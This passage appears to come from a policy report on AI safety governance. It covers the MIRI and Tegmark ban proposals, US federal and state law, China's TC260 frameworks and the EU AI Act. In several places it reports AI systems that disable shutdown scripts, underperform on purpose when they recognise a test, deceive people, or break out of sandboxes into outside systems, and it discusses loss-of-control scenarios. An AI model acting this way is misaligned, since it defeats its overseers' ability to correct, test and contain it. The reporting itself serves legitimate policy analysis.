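MIRI would go much further than pacing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its best-known researchers, set out the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a modern model until it behaves well on the examples they can check, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Developers can correct wrong goals while the model is weaker than they are, but a model far more capable than people could anticipate the correction and prevent it. Ordinary engineering, which learns from failures, would not work because there would be no second attempt after the first serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on developing superintelligence, backed by monitoring of the chips that large training runs need.

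Tegmark, who teaches at MIT and heads the Future of Life Institute, supports a similar policy, but his case for it doesn't require as much certainty of disaster. He thinks AI companies should have to prove their products safe before selling them, as drug companies do. In October 2025 his institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were among the signatories. The ban would still allow most existing AI, including narrow systems for medicine or science.

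Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that developers can make AI safe. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. MIRI's supporters answer that they want a ban that covers China too, and that nobody gains by being first to build something they can't control.

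The two sides differ mostly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of extra research would probably be enough, pacing is reasonable and a ban would give up a great deal for little benefit. If researchers have no reliable way to tell whether a model has the right goals, they would not know when the extra time had been enough. Nobody has settled this, and a successful test of today's models would not settle it, because the disagreement is about future models that may be able to recognise and outwit a test.

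The objection that a halt is infeasible is less decisive when it comes from someone who favours global pacing, because inspectors would probably find it easier to establish that nobody is running a very large training cluster than that everyone is running one at the agreed speed. The greater difficulty is political, since a halt would require the leading companies to give up the product they are spending most of their money on, and the current president has called the danger a hoax.

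### Doubting the route to AGI

Marcus and LeCun disagree that superintelligence is imminent. Marcus argues that models trained to predict text or other data imitate patterns without forming dependable knowledge. They can do very well on problems that resemble their training data and then fail oddly on slightly different ones. He thinks reliable intelligence will need explicit rules and representations combined with neural networks. LeCun, who has spent much of his career at New York University and Meta, puts more weight on the physical world. Children and animals learn how objects behave largely without language, and can predict the effects of their actions. He thinks AI needs a comparable "world model" to plan well, and that making language models larger will not produce one.

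Recent results weaken the strongest form of this view. Models now carry out long software tasks and contribute to research on their successors, and OpenAI has claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations for moving fluids. A sceptic can reply that mathematics and code suit these models unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers. Many of the best systems also combine a language model with software tools and formal proof checkers, which is closer to the hybrid Marcus recommends than to a language model alone. This reply has some force, but it implies that companies can keep adding what the models lack, so there is less reason to expect that progress will be slow.

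Marcus and LeCun also show that people who share doubts about AGI can disagree about regulation. Marcus wants strict rules and an international agency because he thinks unreliable systems are already dangerous. LeCun has opposed rules on research and development because he thinks they would strengthen a few large companies and harm open-source developers. He would rather regulate particular uses. The Hugging Face incident supports Marcus's view that existing systems are dangerous, because the agents damaged other companies' security, whether or not anyone would call them AGI.

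### Federal policy from the Action Plan to the Accord

Federal policy has mostly followed the first camp. In January 2025, Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and in July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan aimed to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and make American technology the standard abroad. It told agencies to look for regulations that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. It also recommended government testing of frontier models for national security risks and more research on understanding and controlling them. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted in a briefing for a January hearing that many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier bipartisan report align with the plan, including those for better evaluations and more computing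 power for researchers.

By September 2026, the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay had made the subject of AI safety hard to avoid. Trump at first rejected new rules. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

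The companies promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
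- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump described it as "morally binding". The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

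The Accord has one advantage over rules tied to a model's release, because its first promise covers training. The third promise is weaker than it looks. It has the auditor assess whether controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*), so a company with poor controls that work as designed could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a good question even though her firm sells AI assessments and would presumably benefit from stricter requirements.

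On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that, for now, the new term covers the same systems as the old one. It therefore includes a lot of software that nobody fears. Tegmark and Trump mean different things by the word when Tegmark calls for a ban on superintelligence and Trump praises it.

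On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They are to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, then report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The Force does not license or inspect models, and none of the four runs the government's testing centre.

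### After the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

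Five days later CBS broadcast the interview in which Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails." He said he would work with Democrats on AI safety, but did not want regulation to put the United States in "a deep second position", according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, as Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports. The two statements are compatible if he would accept only weak guardrails. The Shenzhen statement is much closer to what his administration has done.

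His view still matters a great deal after the elections. Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, so a federal AI law will require either his signature or many Republican votes. Some Republicans are interested. A new House caucus on AI safety has a Republican among its three chairs and more than two dozen members from both parties. It plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system fails or is compromised.

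### What the states require

Three states have gone ahead with binding rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on a new model's capabilities and risks when they release it. They must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

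California also requires large developers to send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, though a summary gives the state much less access than an embedded evaluator would have.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, so the main pressure to comply will probably come from publicity and from the lawsuits that a published failure may encourage.

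Neither law makes companies hire an outside auditor. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual safety audits from 2028. These audits will be a legal duty, unlike the external assessment promised in the Accord. Laws signed in California in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

Anthropic wants federal law to go beyond the transparency rules in California and New York. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers publish regular reports on their overall risk and hire at least one qualified evaluator to review those reports and publish the findings. This would extend something like Illinois's approach nationwide.

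### The fight over federal preemption

The technology industry has for years sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and the administration supports it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict.

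None of these is a statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state law on their own authority, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. His argument is strong for the executive order, which directs federal officials but does not repeal any law. A court could still find that a particular state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

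So far the administration has achieved more by pressure than by litigation. In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring public safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. His bill passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House told the Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on this does not seem to have hurt him.

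The legislative fight has centred on two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In June they proposed a three-year override of state laws, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the override to challenge a wide range of state measures in court. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

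Trahan changed her position after the elections. On 19 November she published an outline under which the federal rules would be a floor, so states could keep or pass stricter ones. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November. With a floor, someone has to decide which law is stricter. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but two states might require audits of different things, and neither law would be plainly more protective.

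The best argument for preemption is that companies sell the same model in every state. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting duties, and that smaller businesses would find compliance hardest. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers wants one consistent national standard. Marcus has a similar worry on a larger scale, about 193 national rulebooks. Schruers's association also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI.

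The burden on small firms is a real concern for broad state laws on chatbots or automated decisions, but it is a poor argument against the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall on a handful of very large companies. Those companies have the resources to meet the strictest state's deadline everywhere, and Amodei, who runs one of them, opposes broad preemption. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave the states in charge of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He objects to freezing state law before Congress has shown it will act, since "three years is a lifetime in AI."

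## China: control at home and a call for global rules

One national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), writes most of China's AI rules, so the country has no equivalent of the American fight over state AI laws. The CAC also polices the internet, and it treats AI partly as another source of online content. China has more binding AI law than the United States does at the federal level, but most of it covers the content that services show the public rather than what a model might do on its own. Internationally, the Chinese government calls for rules made through the UN and a larger say for countries without frontier AI developers.

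### The official case

President Xi Jinping set out the government's case at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) argued that governments can both develop AI and make it safe, comparing it to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He said they should build the laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI "always under human control", while industry puts it to use everywhere. They must also constantly refine measures to "forestall loss of control", he said.

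Xi also said no country should place its own security above that of others or overstretch the idea of national security. Beijing usually describes American export controls in these terms. He encouraged open-source AI. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence, or name any capability at which development should stop.

Xi called AI an asset that contains humanity's collective wisdom. He said countries must cooperate and help the Global South build its own capacity, to bridge the AI divide and prevent "new historical injustice". He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. A new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai is to bring its members together. The training places come to about 1,000 a year, which is a small number for most of the world's states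 to share.

Most of this dates from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The initiative says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and calls for more representation for developing countries. It also calls for testing based on risk levels and supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The government followed it with *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as an international public good. Only the tenth of the plan's 13 points is mainly about safety. The others cover topics such as computing infrastructure, data, standards and the use of AI in industry.

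Many governments have good reason to find this attractive. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan points out that most countries have no frontier laboratory and could be shut out of an economy built on AI. But she finds China's claim to be a developing country increasingly strained, and doubts that Beijing would put diversity ahead of its political preferences. She cites Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese data. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also sees a commercial motive, since cheap open models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology.

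### What officials mean by control

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that in AI policy, the Chinese word usually translated as "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Xi's speech used a more specific term, *shikong*, or "loss of control", which Arcesati reads as AI systems running out of hand. She believes this was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI, but she is unsure whether China's leaders worry about alignment as Western safety researchers do. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power. In this broader sense, even a machine that obeyed every order could threaten human control if officials stopped thinking for themselves.

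### The expert camps

Chinese experts are often blunter about the risk of human extinction than their government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of their comments. MIRI campaigns for a treaty that would need China's signature, so it had a reason to choose encouraging statements, but the people it quotes are prominent.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. He argued that people have given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one could take decades. He signed that year's call for a pause on giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said nobody had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe, which is close to the premise of Tegmark's proposed ban.

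Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, warned in June 2025 that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough. This matters for regulation because regulators who rely on tests need models to behave the same way in tests as they would elsewhere.

Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, worries more about institutions. He says the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be. This view supports the government's preference for the UN, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much Xue is advising the government and how much he is explaining its position.

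Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to address existential risks. Her centre has since taken up the narrower problem of how terrorists and criminal groups could misuse frontier AI, which Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examine in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*. The paper follows talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. Misuse by such groups is a sensible place to begin, because both governments want to keep these tools from terrorists and can say so without restraining their own armies.

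Others in government and industry talk much less about AGI and much more about factories, hospitals and growth. Officials and experts at the July conference called AI "a key variable" in economic growth and promised to integrate it further with industry, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, describes development as a flywheel in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026): innovation produces applications, which fund more innovation. CAICT says companies should build safety into this cycle. It treats safety as a condition of steady growth and does not question whether to pursue AI development.

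Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, thinks Chinese and American experts "largely agree" on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. This is plausible for people like Yao and Bengio. It is less obviously true of the flywheel camp, though many people in the United States share that camp's views.

### Who advises the state

Several of these experts have a formal way to influence policy. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. Companies and laboratories also help draft technical standards through TC260, a body that writes many of China's cybersecurity and AI standards under the CAC's guidance. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to TC260's 2025 safety framework.

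China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Xue, Zeng and Yao are among its leaders. MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, but it had already presented itself at the Paris AI summit that February. Its founders linked existing institutions, including Tsinghua and CAICT, into a network that could represent China in talks with foreign institutes, rather than creating a new agency with a large testing staff.

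That arrangement gave the network respected scientists from the start and kept ministries from competing for control of a new regulator. But CnAISDA, whose leaders warn of extinction, cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. It has power over companies only if the CAC or another ministry takes its advice. Britain's institute also depends on developers' cooperation, so the two differ mainly in testing capacity.

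### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It lists nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical remedies. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is non-binding guidance.

The first version, a year earlier, already covered loss of control, saying that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that version 2.0 added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as the scenario's starting point. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai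 AI Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, called the shift from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

The proposed remedies are for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to build circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An emergency switch is worth having, but it works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system has not already tampered with the switch.

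Version 2.0 also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. A flaw in a popular base model can spread to every product that other developers build on it, and criminals can train a malicious model more easily if they start from a good open-weight one. The framework proposes stronger assessment of such flaws, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer reasonably find unsatisfying. It is more specific about weapons, warning that terrorists could use AI to acquire nuclear, biological or chemical knowledge and telling developers to keep sensitive material in those fields out of the training data.

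TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, reflects the year's incidents. It cites reports of models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test. It also mentions models that broke out of an isolated environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, a clear reference to cases like the Hugging Face incident. The preface says AI is starting to show signs of recursive self-improvement and that its speed and direction could exceed human control.

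TC260 now admits that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot fix every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them. Both criticisms are fair. A Chinese reader could take the first as an argument against Moonshot's business, since it releases open models, and the second as an argument against Anthropic's, since its models are closed.

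According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, an appendix on agents would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and withdraw the agent's credentials when it is retired. The commentary compares this to hiring, supervising and dismissing an employee. Under such rules, someone would have had to approve more of what OpenAI's test agents did, though agents that find an unknown software flaw may not stop to ask.

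Most Western safety researchers would be surprised that Version 3.0 lists export controls that cut off chips and software among the risks inherent in AI, in the same chapter as deceptive models. A shortage of chips can make a service less reliable, but it does not make a model more likely to escape. Listing export controls as a risk lets Chinese diplomats describe ending American chip restrictions as a safety measure.

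Guidance can matter in China even when it isn't legally binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can measure companies against version 3.0. Companies also have reason to follow the CAC's advice because they will probably need its approval for later products, whereas the signatories of the White House Accord face no such regulator.

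TC260 has also turned earlier guidance into standards fairly quickly. Four months after version 1.0, it drafted an outline of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The grades depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

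### What developers must do

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most popular chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice the filing works much like a licence. The provider submits its assessment and supporting documents, the CAC's local office examines and tests the service, and the national office makes the final decision. The CAC publishes lists of the services that have passed, which now number in the hundreds.

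The assessment mostly covers content. Under the Interim Measures, services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that threatens state power or national unity. In February 2024, TC260 issued technical requirements explaining how providers can test for this. They list 31 risks in five groups, from political content and discrimination to infringements of commercial and personal rights. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. TC260 also advised providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but set no pass mark for either.

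In November 2025, SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from China's market regulator and standards administration, replaced those requirements. It is formally a recommended standard. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question how enforceable its stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they change their models.

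The Interim Measures do not cover companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run a powerful internal model without making a filing, the same gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed elsewhere. General cybersecurity law would still apply to a break-in on someone else's server.

China's rules on agents have begun to cover more than content. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents and to recover from it. Their policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and gives users the final say over an agent's decisions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard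 for agents, which Tse says would be the world's first. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into a broader AI law, a stage well before a bill.

Testing may be the weakest part of the system, and a rule that companies must prevent loss of control depends on someone being able to check that they have. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind America's.

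### Whether China wants restraint

MIRI's collection contains good initial evidence that China wants limits on AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, wanted humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". The agreement with Biden is the most concrete of the three, but it was easy to reach because neither leader gave up anything he was known to want.

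MIRI quotes Xi's sentence about keeping AI under human control but omits the next one, in which he attacks the overstretching of national security. It also leaves out his support for open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with a stop button because nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. These omissions don't make the quotations false, but the quotations are much stronger evidence that China is willing to discuss AI governance, as MIRI claims, than that it is willing to stop.

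When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and Altman and Musk agreed, Beijing did not welcome the proposal. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-owned China Daily compared their companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

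Beijing was rejecting Amodei's specific offer, which asked China to cooperate on pacing without any relief from the chip restrictions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) what such cooperation would look like from Beijing. A government that would accept equal limits might refuse unequal ones, so the refusal does not show how Beijing would respond to a better proposal.

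Guo did not make one, however. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), published the following day, he said China gives development and security equal weight and wants prompt safeguards against AI getting out of control. He did not say that anyone should train less powerful models or train more slowly. Version 3.0, released on the day of his first reply, favors development more than he did, calling the promotion of innovation the "first priority".

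Public statements are also weaker evidence of what people think in a one-party state. Officials do not openly contradict Xi, state newspapers follow the party's line, and experts who hold state posts know which criticisms could get them into trouble. If some ministries privately favour a pause, or think warnings about losing control of AI are nonsense, outsiders may never hear about it. Zeng's and Yao's warnings show that the authorities tolerate talk of extinction, but not that the leadership believes it.

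Documents written for domestic officials and companies are a better guide because other parts of the bureaucracy have to act on them. Sheehan and Singer apply this argument to version 2.0, which its drafters released at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN a week later. They conclude that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in what it says and does, but that its detailed work on safety may be making a symbolic concern real.

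Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggests a reason for the change. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of frontier models as distant. Now that the models are catching up, China needs foreign customers and governments to trust them. Lu leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic. The motive may not matter very much, since companies would have to test their agents even if the government only wanted to help exports.

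China probably wants AI it can control, and it has shown it will restrict its own companies to get it. There is little evidence that it wants AI to develop more slowly. Those who hope for a treaty should pay particular attention to whether the agent standard covers models in training, and whether Beijing limits the release of the strongest open-weight models. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may limit these releases, but cannot tell whether the motive would be safety or keeping Chinese know-how at home.

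### Whether China is racing to AGI

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain and that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. Executives say such things to attract staff and investors, but companies that have released a string of frontier models are presumably at least partly sincere.

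The evidence about the state is much less clear. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the meeting came a few months after ChatGPT made general-purpose chatbots famous. Whether readers take the statement as a declaration of intent to build AGI or as an instruction to support chatbots will depend on whether they expect a race.

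Later policy focuses mostly on using AI widely. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets targets for agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets without building anything most people would call AGI. Xi's speech likewise promoted AI Plus and manufacturing.

China's emphasis on applications doesn't prove that Beijing isn't interested in AGI. China is short of the most advanced chips, so it would have reason to emphasize applications even if it hoped to build AGI eventually. For now, the policy could reflect either caution or scarcity. A decision to pool scarce chips for one enormous training run would be much stronger evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Neither AI Plus nor Xi's speech includes such a plan, though a government could keep one secret.

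In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers are trying hard to catch up in a commercial race that would exist even if nobody in either country believed in AGI.

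American officials who say China is racing to AGI therefore claim more than the public evidence supports, at least if they mean a government programme with that goal. But AI Plus should not be reassuring either, because Moonshot and Alibaba can train more capable models without an order from Xi, and the Interim Measures do not require them to file a model with regulators until they offer it to the public.

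## The European Union: binding law for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who sells a highly capable general-purpose model in any of the EU's 27 countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. By contrast, China's binding rules mostly cover what a service shows the public, and the strictest American ones come from individual states.

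Supporters of the Act argue that lawsuits and fines after the fact are not enough for harms as large as an engineered epidemic, because they cannot undo the damage. They also argue that a company racing its rivals has a reason to judge its own product safe enough. They therefore want a public authority to set duties in advance, with penalties for breaking them. They expect foreign companies to comply rather than lose access to about 450 million potential customers. Few other governments have tried setting such duties. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any jurisdiction they studied outside the EU.

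### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but has no category for AGI. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* applies this term to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

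Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The legal definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market. The effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

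This spares regulators the argument over what counts as AGI, and a company can't escape its duties by denying that it has built AGI. But the Act has only one upper tier. A model slightly more capable than GPT-4 and a model that could run a laboratory's research by itself would both belong to it, and the law relies mainly on the developer's own risk assessment to tell them apart.

### From training run to release

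Suppose a Californian company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will cross it. The notice may therefore be due before training ends.

To contest the presumption, the company must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the amount of compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its size, training data and number of users. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert,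 which requires a simple majority. The European Commission's *Article 51* allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops. The Commission is currently reviewing the figure.

Once the model is in the upper class, the company has four continuing duties, set out in *Article 55*, which RGPD reprints. It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Finally, it must protect the model and the computers that hold it, since a thief with a copy could remove the safeguards.

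A company in Europe may release its model without the Commission's approval, but can be held responsible for it later. In China, a company must wait for the regulator's decision on its filing before releasing a public chatbot. Models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

### The Code of Practice

Phrases such as "state of the art" make it unclear to developers what they must do, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that turns the duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the member states accept the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

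The safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible sources includes deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. This account of loss of control is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Bengio fear than anything in the Act's articles.

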